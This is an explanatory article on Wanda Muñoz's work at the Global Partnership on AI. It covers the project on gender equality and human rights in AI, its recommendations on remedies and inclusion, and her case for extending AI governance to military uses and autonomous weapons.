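# Wanda Muñoz at the Global Partnership on AI: human rights, inclusion and military AI

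## Who is Wanda Muñoz, and what did she do at the Global Partnership on AI?

Wanda Muñoz is a Mexican consultant on disability rights, gender equality and humanitarian disarmament, which is arms control focused on the harm weapons do to people. From 2020 to 2022 she was one of Mexico's experts at the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative whose experts carried out projects on AI policy. She helped propose one of those projects, on gender equality and diversity in AI, and later worked on its reports under contract. She also campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons and argues that laws and ethics frameworks for AI should cover military uses. Both concerns go back to her earlier work with people injured by landmines.

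### What GPAI was

GPAI started in June 2020 with fifteen founding members. The idea was a little older. In GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report* for 2022, Joanna Shields, the outgoing chair of the experts, traced it to Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron and to the G7 presidencies of 2018 and 2019. By the time she wrote, GPAI had 25 members. The OECD's *Responsible AI Working Group* page describes it as the first intergovernmental institution with a permanent focus on AI. (The OECD is the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly rich countries that had already adopted its own AI principles.)

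According to Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, the Terms of Reference tasked GPAI with bringing countries and experts together to guide the adoption of AI "grounded in human rights, inclusion, diversity, gender equality", innovation and economic growth, among other things. The shorter mission statement on the OECD's page omits gender equality.

Member governments sat on a Council, which set priorities and approved projects. The experts worked in four groups: responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. FCC Singapore's copy of the founding statement, *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, describes the supporting bodies as a secretariat at the OECD in Paris and Centres of Expertise in Montréal and Paris for administration and research. The Montréal centre, CEIMIA, looked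 after the Responsible AI Working Group, which Muñoz joined.

The experts had no power over anyone. They wrote reports, made recommendations and tried to start pilot projects, which governments could take up or not. They evidently saw this as a limitation, because their overarching request in the 2022 GPAI annual report was for a stronger relationship with member governments, and they asked those governments to consider adopting particular projects.

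The working group's remit was the responsible development, use and governance of "human-centred" AI, in line with the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. In practice it took on a few subjects at a time: climate, drug discovery, pandemics and social media. In the social media project, for example, the experts wanted to know whether recommender systems, the software that picks what each user sees, push people towards extremist content. They concluded that only the platforms' own internal experiments could answer this, and proposed a way for governments to put the question to the companies. They then spent a year looking for a company willing to try it.

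Governments chose most of the experts. According to GPAI's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* (2020), the founding members designated the first 30, except those UNESCO recommended. By 2022 people could also nominate themselves. However they were chosen, experts acted "with full independence" inside the group, so although Mexico nominated Muñoz, she did not speak for it.

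She was also in a minority there. In 2020, 63 per cent of the group's 30 members came from universities and 13 per cent, about four people, came from non-profits. The co-chairs acknowledged that the group needed more members from the Global South, the countries of Africa, Latin America, Asia and the Pacific that have had little say in AI policy. They repeated the point two years later, when the group had more than doubled in size.

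In mid-2024 GPAI and the OECD merged their work in what they called an integrated partnership. Until then GPAI's reports had carried a notice that it was a separate entity, even though the OECD housed its secretariat. GPAI stopped updating its own website, and the OECD's *Working Group on Responsible AI* page now holds the archive of the group's reports. Six projects from the 2024 work plan, including the one on gender equality and diversity that Muñoz had helped to start, continued under the old governance arrangements, though the merger affected the formal status of their output.

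### Muñoz's route to GPAI

Muñoz described her career in an interview with the Nobel Women's Initiative, a group founded by women who had won the Nobel Peace Prize. The interview seems to date from about 2020, since it discusses the Covid pandemic and the initiative honoured her that year. She said she had begun fifteen years earlier, working on the rights of people with disabilities and on victim assistance, which means helping people injured by mines and other explosive weapons get the care, income and legal rights they are due. Many of the injured were women and children who had never fought, and this drew her into disarmament. She worked on carrying out the Mine Ban Treaty, then joined the campaign against cluster munitions, where she contributed to the victim assistance provisions of the convention that bans them.

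Her interest in gender came from the same work. Men and women both lost limbs and livelihoods to mines, she said, but husbands also abandoned the injured women, who then raised their children alone. A woman in that position faces discrimination for being poor, disabled, a victim of war and a woman, and Muñoz added that Indigenous and Afrodescendent women face still more. Considering these overlapping disadvantages later became a stated part of the GPAI project's approach.

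Muñoz came to AI through the issue of weapons, after joining the Human Security Network in Latin America and the Caribbean (SEHLAC), which belongs to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition against autonomous weapons. The A+ Alliance's directory entry *Wanda Muñoz* dates her involvement with AI to 2017, first through the question of how autonomous weapons fit with international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), and later through human rights and AI more widely. The A+ Alliance promotes what it calls inclusive algorithms and backs the Feminist AI Research Network, to which Muñoz also belongs.

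The International Committee of the Red Cross defines autonomous weapons as weapons that, once someone has activated them, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Such a weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general "target profile", so the person who activated it does not choose, and may not know, whom or what it will hit, or exactly when and where. In the interview, Muñoz defines killer robots more loosely, as weapons that can select a target and decide whether to attack without "meaningful human control". People can disagree about how much control is meaningful, whereas the Red Cross definition depends on whether a human intervenes at all after activation.

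In the same interview, she moved from weapons to AI in general. She argued that technology is not neutral and that one has to ask who will benefit from it and who will be harmed. She worried about groups historically excluded from power and resources, such as women, Indigenous Peoples, racialised people, people with disabilities and migrants. So she had outlined a position on civilian AI at about the time Mexico's foreign ministry nominated her to GPAI.

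### Her role, year by year

The working group first met on 31 July 2020. Within a month its members decided to start with a survey of what others were already doing on responsible AI, and in September they advertised for a consultant to do it. Nine members volunteered to judge the bids and supervise the winner, and the 2020 GPAI report lists "Wanda Muñoz, SEHLAC Mexico" among them. They chose The Future Society, a think tank, from nine bidders and met its team repeatedly that autumn to review drafts.

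The Future Society presented 30 promising initiatives. It also found that many efforts in the field had struggled to gather representative input, and it advised the working group to develop and spread good practices on diversity and inclusion. The group agreed, but it planned five committees straight away, on drug discovery, climate, education, social media and governance, and put diversity and inclusion under its long-term vision. This is the earliest trace in the group's annual reports of what became the gender equality and diversity project. Nothing in the report ties the recommendation to Muñoz, who was one of nine supervisors.

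Little is documented about Muñoz's work at GPAI in 2021. GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2021) lists her for Mexico among 35 experts. The list's heading names the Data Governance Working Group, presumably a leftover from a shared template, since the names and the total match the responsible AI group. The responsible AI group ran two projects of its own that year, on the environment and on social media, and she was on neither committee. She may still have contributed in other ways, as members also met in plenary and discussed each other's work.

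The proposal took shape in 2022. By then the Council had made the impact of AI on human rights one of its top three priorities, with a focus on gender equality and inclusiveness and attention to people with disabilities. GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2022) lists a workshop in February that covered human rights, project proposals from the experts in March, and a work plan on 29 April. This process produced three new projects, subject to the Council's approval at the Tokyo summit in November. "Towards Real Diversity and Gender Equality in Artificial Intelligence" was listed first. Its stated aim was to give the AI field, and in particular states as "duty bearers" under human rights law, the tools and commitment to work on gender and diversity throughout the life of an AI system, with indicators to measure the results.

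Muñoz was probably one of several people who originated the project, and perhaps the leading one. The A+ Alliance entry credits her with having led the project's design, but directory entries of this kind are usually based on information the person has supplied. The project's final report, from 2024, names her among its initial proposers, which implies that there were others.

The 2022 report is the last annual report to list her as a member, by then one of 64 experts. A later biography likewise gives her term as 2020 to 2022. *The risks of autonomous weapons* (Díaz Figueroa, Henao Orozco and colleagues, 2023), an article on autonomous weapons and disability that she wrote with three colleagues, appeared online in 2022 and describes her as an independent GPAI expert nominated by Mexico. GPAI's page *Working Group on Responsible AI*, which dates from after she left, does not list her among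 the participants.

But she stayed on the project. Its 2023 and 2024 reports list her as a contracted contributor from the Feminist AI Research Network, no longer from SEHLAC. CEIMIA's *Towards real diversity and gender equality in artificial intelligence* also lists her in the ten-person advisory group. The project's leads were Paola Ricaurte of the Tecnológico de Monterrey, another of Mexico's nominees, and Benjamin Prud'homme of Mila, the AI institute in Montréal. So Muñoz went from being a government nominee with a say in which projects the group put forward to working as a specialist on a project others ran.

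### Whose views the reports express

The team published an interim report in November 2023. The final report came out a year later under a new title, *Towards Substantive Equality in Artificial Intelligence*. Substantive equality means equality in actual outcomes and opportunities, not only in the rules. Mila hosted the launch on 26 November, according to Research ICT Africa's *Mila, CEIMIA and GPAI launch report and policy guide on gender equality* (2024).

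Many people contributed to the report. Research ICT Africa was a "key delivery partner". IT for Change's own account, *Towards Substantive Equality in Artificial Intelligence*, says the Indian organisation helped build the framework for analysing the regional consultations and contributed specific policy recommendations. Muñoz's name on the list shows that she worked on the report, but not which passages she drafted or whether she argued unsuccessfully against any of them.

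The recommendations also do not commit any government. GPAI's early reports carried a notice that they reflected the experts' personal opinions. The OECD says that the experts planned the 2024 reports before the merger, so GPAI and OECD members did not have to approve them, and that readers should not take the reports as those members' positions. The 2024 report therefore presents the views of a large group of specialists, and its arguments have to be judged on their merits.

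The topics the working group left out are no better a guide to Muñoz's views. In 2020 the group mentioned peace as a theme it might take up from mid-2021, but the OECD's archive of its work has no report devoted to weapons or military uses of AI, even though Muñoz, a member, was campaigning on that subject. To learn her views, readers have to rely on what she said or signed herself: the interview, the article on disability, and a policy paper that she and eight other Mexican experts published on 10 August 2024.

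*Hacia una política de inteligencia artificial centrada en los derechos humanos* ("Towards an artificial intelligence policy centred on human rights"; Ricaurte, Cortés et al., 2024) brought together nine Mexicans who had served at GPAI or belonged to the Feminist AI Research Network. Muñoz was in both groups. By then she described herself as an independent consultant on gender equality, human rights and AI, and belonged to Women for Ethical AI, a UNESCO platform. The nine wrote in a personal capacity, primarily for Mexico's president, legislators and judges. They urged them to design a national AI policy and to involve the people most likely to suffer from AI in the decisions. The paper's scope was wider than that of the GPAI working group's projects. It has a chapter on defence and military use, as well as chapters on health, education and employment, and one of its main recommendations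 is that Mexico regulate the use of AI by its police and armed forces.

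## What does a human rights-based approach to AI require?

The approach starts from existing law. Under human rights treaties, people hold rights, such as those to equality, privacy and social security, and the states that have ratified the treaties have duties to them. A state must not violate these rights, must protect people from violations by others, such as companies, and must take active steps to put the rights into practice. GPAI's 2023 interim report and 2024 final report apply this scheme to AI, so they address governments first and companies second. The United Nations (2025), in a background note for a round table on disability, also treats existing treaties as the guide for all technologies, including AI. A person harmed by an automated decision can therefore claim a right without waiting for an AI treaty.

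A company that adopts voluntary ethics principles chooses them, decides what they mean and can drop them later. If it promises "fairness" in its charter and its software treats someone unfairly, that person can complain only to the company. Under human rights law, the person has a claim and the state has a duty to provide a remedy. A report to the UN Human Rights Council (2025) similarly argues for legal frameworks, on the ground that they hold governments and corporations accountable for transparency and fairness. The GPAI project allows for some voluntary measures, such as certificates for AI design processes that meet equality standards, but most of its recommendations on harm and redress need legislation or binding rules.

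### Why correcting the data is not enough

An invented case illustrates the reports' idea of equality. A ministry decides how many hours of paid home help to give people who cannot manage alone, including older people, people recovering from surgery and people with disabilities. It buys a system that estimates each applicant's hours, which the developers train on ten years of past decisions. At the time of those decisions, applicants had to fill in a long online form that screen readers could not handle. Many people with disabilities left parts of it blank and got less help than they needed, and others gave up. The system learns this pattern and gives people with disabilities fewer hours than other applicants with similar needs. One of them, Elena, needs 30 hours a week and gets 18.

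The 2023 report gives an example of this kind, citing *Rights of persons with disabilities* (2021), a study for the UN by Gerard Quinn, then its special rapporteur on the subject.

The system fails on substantive equality because people with disabilities end up with less help for similar needs. The ministry could reply that it applies one formula to everybody and that the system does not record disability, but this only meets the standard of formal equality, meaning identical treatment under the rules. International disability law also tends to favour substantive equality. The Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities counts a refusal to make reasonable adjustments as discrimination, and Quinn takes the convention's norms as the "basic yardsticks" for judging AI.

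According to the GPAI reports, fixing the training data is not enough because inequality is structural, arising from institutions and the distribution of power, and biased data is one of its products. In Elena's case, better data might raise the estimates for people who applied, but it would not help those who gave up on the form, let a caseworker overrule the system, or give Elena a way to appeal. *AI for everyone?*, a summary of the project on the OECD's AI policy site, finds the same gaps in the design, development and governance of AI as in its data.

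Repairing data is still worthwhile, even if it is not enough on its own. Retraining the model may well be the fastest way to restore Elena's twelve hours. The structural view also makes success harder to measure, because it is easier for a ministry to test whether a model's errors are evenly spread than whether the ministry has removed the causes of exclusion.

### The recommendations, applied to one claimant

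The 2024 report makes fourteen recommendations. The first eight are mostly about who takes part in designing and governing AI. The last six are about preventing harm and access to justice, and they would apply at different points in Elena's case.

Two recommendations would apply before the ministry switched the system on. Recommendation 10 calls for obligatory human rights impact assessments, to be completed before deployment and made public. The ministry would have to examine how the system might affect people with disabilities and compare it with non-technological options, such as hiring more caseworkers or writing a shorter form. If the ministry only looked for ways to make the system safer, it would be assuming that it should have one. Quinn points out that the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights already call on businesses to assess their products in consultation with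 the people affected. The GPAI report would make assessment compulsory. But a ministry that assesses its own purchase has an incentive to approve it, so the requirement's effect depends largely on whether outsiders read the published assessment and can act on it.

Recommendation 11 concerns public procurement, the rules by which governments buy things. With guidelines written for AI, the ministry's contract could require the vendor to supply test results for different groups and to let auditors examine the system. Without such terms, the vendor could later refuse, citing trade secrets. Quinn mentions that the UN's own disability strategy uses procurement to promote equality. Recommendation 11 is probably the easiest of the six to adopt, since a government can often change what it demands from suppliers without a new law.

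Once Elena has her decision, she needs to know how the ministry reached it. Recommendation 9 would give her a right to information about the algorithm and the data behind it, in a form she can understand. *Policy Guide for Implementing Transformative AI Policy Recommendations*, which accompanies the report and is by Hellegren Létourneau, Ricaurte Quijano and Prud'homme, adds a demanding standard called "post facto adequation". Whenever a public body relies on an inference from machine learning, a human official must be able to explain it from the available data. If no official could explain why Elena got 18 hours, the ministry could not rely on the figure. Strict application would keep some opaque models out of public decisions altogether, but officials would be encouraged to invent a plausible reason afterwards if the standard were applied loosely.

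Suppose Elena then goes to court. Ordinarily a claimant has to prove her case, but Elena has only her own letter, while the ministry and the vendor hold everyone else's results. Recommendation 14 would ease that burden. If she showed, for instance, that most members of her local disability organisation had their hours cut, the ministry would have to prove that it had not discriminated. EU law already shifts the burden of proof this way in workplace discrimination cases. The guide tells governments to revise their rules of evidence but does not say how much a claimant should have to show first, which is the detail courts and ministries would dispute.

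If Elena wins, someone has to pay, but the ministry may blame the vendor's model, and the vendor may answer that the ministry set the budget the model had to meet. Recommendation 12 is that governments revise the law on defective products and on fault to fit AI systems, using "contextual liability". This presumably means that each party should be responsible for its actual part in the harm. Elena could then be compensated without first having to work out which of the two was to blame, provided that the legislature wrote the rule that way.

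This assumes that Elena complains. She may not, either because 18 hours looks ordinary when she can't see other people's decisions, or because she fears losing the hours she has. Recommendation 13 would let equality bodies, the public institutions that deal with discrimination, complain to a supervisory authority without an identifiable victim. It may be the most useful of the six recommendations for this kind of harm, because the discrimination shows up only when somebody compares thousands of decisions, and the people who abandoned the form have no decision to appeal.

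### How a government would carry them out

Hellegren Létourneau and colleagues wrote their guide for the people in charge of national AI strategies, justice and human rights officials, and regulators. Muñoz took part in the working sessions that helped shape it. The guide sets out eight steps, numbered 0 to 7, which governments are meant to revisit as they go along.

In the early steps, officials identify the groups that an AI project may affect, bring them into a committee and agree on goals, with budgets and indicators. In step 3, officials list the rights at risk and check whether existing treaties and national laws protect them. Elena's government might then find that its benefits tribunal has no power to see a vendor's model. Steps 4 and 5 cover support for participants and inclusive design.

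Step 6, on law reform, puts most of the six recommendations into effect. Under the guide, governments should review whether their laws hold both domestic and foreign providers accountable for discriminatory harm, and revise them or pass new ones if they do not. People must be able to seek a remedy without fear of reprisal. When groups' interests conflict, the authorities should apply the tests of legitimacy, necessity and proportionality, which human rights lawyers use to decide whether a restriction on a right is acceptable. In step 7, governments audit the systems and keep a public record of discriminatory outcomes. Elena's ministry could publish the average hours it grants to each group every year and the number of decisions it has corrected.

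The guide is better as a checklist than as a manual. It contains no model clauses or cost estimates, and it leaves each government to set its own priorities. It pairs its recommendations with "promising practices", but those for laws and regulations are a Māori model for governing data, an index that compares countries' AI policies and a project that monitors technology used on migrants. None is a statute on liability or the burden of proof, so a minister who wanted to know how such a statute had worked elsewhere would have to look beyond the guide. *AI for everyone?* concedes that what governments can realistically do will vary enormously with their laws, technical capacity and resources.

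### Objections

To find out whether the system gives people with disabilities fewer hours, an auditor has to know which applicants have disabilities. Privacy law often restricts this information, along with data on ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, so Recommendation 3 would permit processing such "special categories" of data to detect discrimination. But this would expose the data of the people the report is meant to protect, many of whom have reason to distrust the state. A list of claimants with psychiatric diagnoses could leak, or another agency could use it to look for fraud.

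The reply is to allow the processing of sensitive data only for a narrow purpose and under safeguards. The guide also calls for strong institutional protection for social-sector datasets and respect for the data sovereignty of Indigenous Peoples, meaning their authority over data about them. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, took a similar approach to high-risk systems. It let providers use sensitive data to detect and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic data, would not suffice, and required them to delete the sensitive data afterwards.

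Such safeguards address much of the worry about misuse, but the report also covers overlapping disadvantages, which make the problem harder. Suppose the ministry has 10,000 applicants, of whom 1,500 have disabilities. If half of those are women and a tenth of the women are Indigenous, only 75 applicants are Indigenous women with disabilities, or about five in each of fifteen districts. People in groups that small are easy to identify even without names, and an auditor could not distinguish discrimination from chance in a single district. The auditor might have to interview people instead, which is slower but does not require a database.

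Engineers may also object that human rights law is too general to build from. The duty not to discriminate does not specify an error rate to aim for. Some common statistical definitions of fairness cannot all be met at once when groups differ in their underlying rates of need, and human rights law does not specify which to choose. A defender can answer that human rights law is meant to set general duties, which legislators and standards bodies then turn into technical rules, as they have done with accessible buildings. An impact assessment turns those duties into specific questions about one system.

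That answer is right in principle, but translating law into technical standards can take years. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the European Commission asked for technical standards for high-risk AI in May 2023. The standards bodies missed the deadline of April 2025 and then a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, even though they were working from a statute far more detailed than any human rights treaty.

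A further objection is that human rights treaties bind states directly but companies only indirectly. The Guiding Principles give companies a "responsibility to respect" human rights, but they are not binding law. The project replies that the state's duty to protect human rights obliges it to regulate companies, and the recommendations on procurement and liability would turn this responsibility into contract terms and grounds for a lawsuit. This works well when the vendor needs the government's business or has assets in the country. A small state has less leverage over a large foreign supplier, and the guide's instruction to hold "transnational providers" accountable does not increase that leverage.

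In Elena's case, the state is causing the harm. It has a duty to protect her but also an interest in a cheaper benefits system, so how well the approach works for her depends on how independent the courts, regulators and equality bodies that can rule against the ministry are.

### Uptake in 2025 and 2026

A limited search found no law or government policy from these two years that cites the report or the guide. But the OECD's AI policy site has listed both since May 2025, and the UN-backed Internet Governance Forum has a summary of the recommendations on its website. Mpho Moyo also gave a training session based on the report at the African School on Internet Governance in May 2025.

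The AI Act contains some comparable duties, but the EU adopted it before the 2024 report came out, so it can't count as uptake. It classes systems that public authorities use to grant or reduce essential benefits as high-risk, and it requires public bodies to assess how such systems affect fundamental rights before using them. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in June 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release, reports that members approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the Council's final approval on 29 June. The high-risk rules that cover benefits now apply from 2 December 2027, so a claimant like Elena in an EU country has to wait sixteen months longer for them.

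## How did the project try to include the Global South and marginalised groups?

The project's premise came from a survey that the working group commissioned from consultants in 2020. The resulting report, The Future Society's *Areas for Future Action in Responsible AI*, draws on a catalogue of 214 initiatives. It notes a general lack of representative input and adds that the sample "suggests an underrepresentation" of initiatives from the Global South and from marginalised communities, including people with disabilities, Indigenous groups, LGBTI+ people, people in poverty and migrants.

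In its 2023 report, the gender equality project put this more strongly, finding that responsible AI initiatives did not sufficiently include the Global South and marginalised communities. The original evidence doesn't quite support that. The consultants had two months, started from existing inventories, and said their catalogue was not meant to be comprehensive. If those inventories had missed a community project in Bolivia because nobody had written about it in English, the catalogue could easily have missed it too. The imbalance is plausible, but some of it may be due to where people had looked for initiatives.

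Muñoz helped supervise the 2020 report but was probably not an author. The working group's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Raja Chatila, write in their foreword that The Future Society "acted independently" but consulted the steering committee and the other members. The committee met four times, so she had several chances to press for attention to disability or the Global South, but there is no record of which comments were hers.

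The Future Society proposed that GPAI write an inclusion strategy to find out who was missing, publish material in more languages, and work with bodies such as UNESCO to invite marginalised groups to contribute. It also pointed to UNESCO's AI ethics recommendation, for which UNESCO had surveyed experts from 155 countries, held 12 regional and sub-regional consultations and received about 50,000 comments. GPAI had far less reach than UNESCO, and its own attempt was much smaller.

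### Who took part

By November 2023 the project team had approached more than 284 people and consulted 180, from 46 countries in five regions. It relied partly on organisations that already worked in those regions, such as Derechos Digitales, a digital rights group that ran the consultations in Latin America. The team also interviewed 16 Indigenous people and asked 19 community organisations for their views, and eight individuals and organisations agreed to give them.

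That last figure counts both people and organisations, so it isn't an exact response rate. But even if all eight came from different organisations, fewer than half of those approached took part, compared with nearly two-thirds of the individuals in the main consultations. The groups the project most wanted to hear from were the hardest to reach. One likely reason is that a professor can answer questions about AI policy as part of a salaried job, while a community organisation with two employees has to take time away from other work.

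According to the final report, about 200 people from over 50 countries took part. The project later presented its recommendations at the Internet Governance Forum. The session description, *Building Truly Inclusive AI Governance Practices* (2025), gives nearly the same figures for the report and the policy guide together.

### What the consultations found

The project found that institutions mistake access for inclusion. A ministry that puts its benefits form online gives people with an internet connection access to it, but does not include applicants in deciding which questions to ask or whether software should judge the answers. A government can make the same mistake in AI policy by inviting an Indigenous organisation to a meeting about a system after buying it.

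Participants also said that certain kinds of knowledge are excluded. If officials and developers count only technical or academic knowledge as expertise, they treat the people who live with a system as a source of anecdotes, even when those people know best why it fails. Unequal resources make this worse, since a group without money, computing power or staff can't build an alternative system or spend months arguing about someone else's.

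Five civil society coalitions made a similar argument after a UN meeting on AI governance. In their joint *Civil Society Read Out Report* (Global Network Initiative, 2026), they write that 2.2 billion people are still offline and largely absent from the data used to develop AI. They doubt that connectivity alone will solve this. They add that developers increasingly train models on the output of earlier models, which could make today's gaps harder to fill.

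This supports the project's findings, but it is not fully independent confirmation. Derechos Digitales belongs to several of the coalitions, according to its own page for the *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), so some of the agreement may come from the same people repeating their argument.

### Two tracks, and the recommendations on participation

The project responded with a twin-track method, which disability and gender policy had used long before anyone applied it to AI. Under this method, a government makes its general programmes work for everybody while also taking specific measures for groups that those programmes have failed.

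In the invented case of Elena, whose ministry gave her too little home help, the general track would include a form that works with screen readers. The specific track might include a grant to her local disability organisation to help its members apply and to tell the ministry what was going wrong. If the ministry only fixed the form, people who had given up on it years earlier might never hear about the change. The grant alone would leave the organisation still helping people through a bad form.

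The consultations also combined regional discussions for a range of participants with separate interviews and outreach for Indigenous people and community groups.

Recommendations 1, 2 and 4 to 8 apply this to participation in the design and governance of AI. The design measures include the voluntary certificates. The aim for governance is that historically marginalised groups take part in public decisions about AI and get the support they need to do so, for instance through the committees in the policy guide.

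The certificates fit awkwardly with the project's own idea of equality because they cover the design process and don't guarantee equal outcomes. A vendor could hire a diverse team, consult widely, earn its certificate and still sell Elena's ministry a system that gives people with disabilities fewer hours. A certificate could still be a useful condition for bidding on a contract if the ministry also tests the product.

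Committees have a different weakness, in that officials can listen politely and change nothing. Elena's organisation would have far more influence before the ministry signed a contract than after. If the ministry's indicator is the number of meetings the organisation attended, it is again measuring access. The ministry would learn more by publishing what the organisation asked for, which requests the ministry accepted and why it turned down the rest.

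A single organisation may not speak for everyone in a group. One run mainly by wheelchair users may know little about how an automated assessment treats people with psychiatric diagnoses, and a government may prefer to invite whichever organisation criticises it least. Inviting several organisations reduces this risk but costs more and takes longer. The extra money and time seem easy to justify for a system that decides how much care people get.

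### Māori data governance

The policy guide's "promising practices" include a Māori model for governing data. Te Kāhui Raraunga, a Māori trust, published its *Māori Data Governance Model* in 2023 for use across New Zealand's public service. The model's eight "pou", or pillars, cover matters such as how agencies collect, protect, share and reuse data. It goes further than consultation because its premise is that Māori should have authority over data about their people, language and lands.

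Suppose a health agency wants to train a system on patient records, many of them from Māori patients. In an ordinary consultation, the agency would describe its plan, ask for comments and then decide on its own. Under the Māori approach, it would have to share decisions with Māori representatives about whether to use the records, for what purpose and who would benefit, and the representatives could refuse a use. Because the approach is not law, its effect depends on how far agencies choose to follow it.

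It also conflicts with some other ideas about inclusion. In 2020 The Future Society recommended open access to information and infrastructure, and praised Open Kinyarwanda, a project in which Rwandan developers, translators and users built an open-source set of voice recordings in their language. Open data lets a student in Kigali build a speech tool without paying anyone, but it also lets a foreign company build one and sell it back to Rwandans. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, instead kept control over who may use its recordings of the Māori language.

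The better approach probably depends on whether a community worries more about software not supporting its language or about outsiders profiting from that language. The Māori approach also needs institutions with the authority to act for a community. Māori have tribal organisations and a treaty with the Crown. Migrants from thirty countries, or people with disabilities spread across a population, have no obvious equivalent, so governments could not simply copy the model for them.

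### The project by its own standard

The project criticised institutions for mistaking access for inclusion, but many of the people it consulted were highly educated and had good internet connections. About 84 per cent of those who answered its questionnaire held a master's or doctoral degree, and it held consultations only online. Government and industry were under-represented.

The results are best read as the views of specialists, many of them close to the affected groups, and they can't show how common a problem is within those groups. An Indigenous lawyer with a doctorate may know a great deal about how her community experiences automated decisions, and the staff of regional organisations often deal with such cases every day. But the people most likely to depend on a badly designed benefits system generally don't have postgraduate degrees. Meeting online helps people who can't travel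 because of a disability, a visa or the cost, but it excluded those without internet access.

The shortage of officials and company staff also matters because the recommendations set out what governments should do, and several would change how companies design and sell products. Officials could have told the team which proposals their ministries could afford, and vendors could have said which records they already kept. The working group could not easily fill this gap itself. According to GPAI's 2020 report, 17 per cent of the group's members (about five people) then worked in the private sector and 7 per cent (about two) in the public sector.

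Before the final report, the team extended the consultations and held working sessions for the policy guide. The number of participants rose by about 20, and the number of countries by at least five. If the two counts are comparable, the newcomers made up roughly a tenth of all participants, enough to add a missing country or profession but too few to change the overall profile much. The guide probably mattered more, because it gave officials steps to follow in order as well as a list of demands.

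### Participation at the UN in 2026

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every UN member state, unlike GPAI's Council. Digital Watch's *United Nations to hold first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva* describes it as a platform that the UN General Assembly established for governments and other stakeholders. It first met on 6 and 7 July 2026.

This is a clear improvement for governments of the Global South. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, argued in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that a handful of large economies cannot decide alone how AI is governed. It also warned that poorer countries could become dependent on foreign AI, including systems that companies had trained on those countries' national data.

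The programme on eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) set aside two hours of the opening plenary segments for governments and one for everyone else, including civil society groups. That is not an unreasonable split for a UN meeting. The timetable was harder on small delegations. The sessions on AI's opportunities and on AI divides ran at the same time that afternoon, so an organisation that could afford to send only one person had to choose between them.

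Concerns from the Global South reached the agenda. Before the meeting, two networks of civil society groups from developing countries called on the Dialogue to redress injustices in how AI is developing, Third World Network reported. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists access and capacity among the four main themes, along with AI's opportunities, safety and human rights.

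Marginalised groups' concerns were better represented than the groups themselves. The civil society report by five coalitions found that women and Indigenous Peoples were insufficiently represented throughout, and that governments had little direct exchange with other participants. The coalitions have an interest in getting more speaking time, and they give no head count. But their requests for the next Dialogue are specific and probably reflect problems at this one. They ask for help with visas, confirmation to speakers that they are on the list, at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels, and a way to contribute for people who cannot attend or do not get the floor.

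Some of the conversation the coalitions wanted took place on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue closed, when the Global Network Initiative and an Indian research centre brought together participants from civil society, academia and elsewhere at the UN's Geneva headquarters. The session built on talks held in February during the India AI Impact Summit, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026). Such meetings help groups agree on what they want, but do not give them direct contact with the governments that will negotiate.

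Including the Global South and including marginalised groups are different aims that can conflict. The South Centre calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" for its countries. The coalitions, some of which also represent the Global South, want states to treat AI governance as a human rights issue and not only a developmental one. A government may seek computing capacity and a larger share of AI's benefits through the UN, while an Indigenous community in the same country wants the right to refuse a system the government plans to buy.

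## Why should AI governance cover military uses?

Civilian AI rules already address harms such as biased decisions that nobody can explain or answer for. Muñoz argues that the same harms can occur in weapons, where they may kill people, so she sees no good reason for AI laws and ethics frameworks to exclude military uses, as most do. Governments have serious arguments for regulating armed forces separately, but these hold only if adequate separate rules exist. In November 2026 the UN's talks on autonomous weapons again ended without an agreement to negotiate a treaty.

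She made the case at greatest length in a chapter of *Missing Links in AI Governance* (Prud’homme, Régis and Farnadi, 2023), written with Branka Marijan of Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute. They wrote the chapter in 2021, and the book came out in March 2023, according to Mila (2023). Her earlier report with Díaz for SEHLAC, *Los riesgos de las armas autónomas* (2020), covers the risks of autonomous weapons for Latin America. She returned to the subject in 2025 on a live panel in Mexico City for *AI in Gaza*, an episode of the podcast Computer Says Maybe (the episode notes misspell her name as "Muñez").

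### From unfair decisions to weapons

On the panel, Muñoz made the argument by asking why people who work on responsible AI, and worry that a biased system could shut someone out of education, would let the same kind of system put the right to life at risk.

Muñoz starts from a point few people would dispute, that civilian frameworks treat bias, opacity and missing accountability as harms. She then argues that these flaws carry over into weapons. Marijan and Muñoz cite the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who expects most militaries to adopt general-purpose applications based on algorithms related to commercial ones. They also cite a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, in which some commercial programs made errors on more than 34 per cent of darker-skinned women and on a far smaller share of light-skinned men.

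Those programs guessed people's gender from photographs, which is not what a weapon would do. The study shows that commercial vision software can fail badly for some groups while working well for others. Similar failures in weapons are therefore plausible, but how often they would happen is unknown, because the study didn't test weapons and armies rarely publish such figures.

Finally, errors matter more in war. Muñoz points out that civilian life is relatively controlled, whereas conditions in a conflict change constantly. Elena, the fictional claimant whose ministry cut her home help, could at least appeal and get her hours back.

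### The crutch

The chapter gives the example of a weapon that mistakes a crutch for a gun. Someone who uses a wheelchair or a walker may also differ from other people in height, speed and reactions. Marijan and Muñoz doubt that developers would include such differences in their data.

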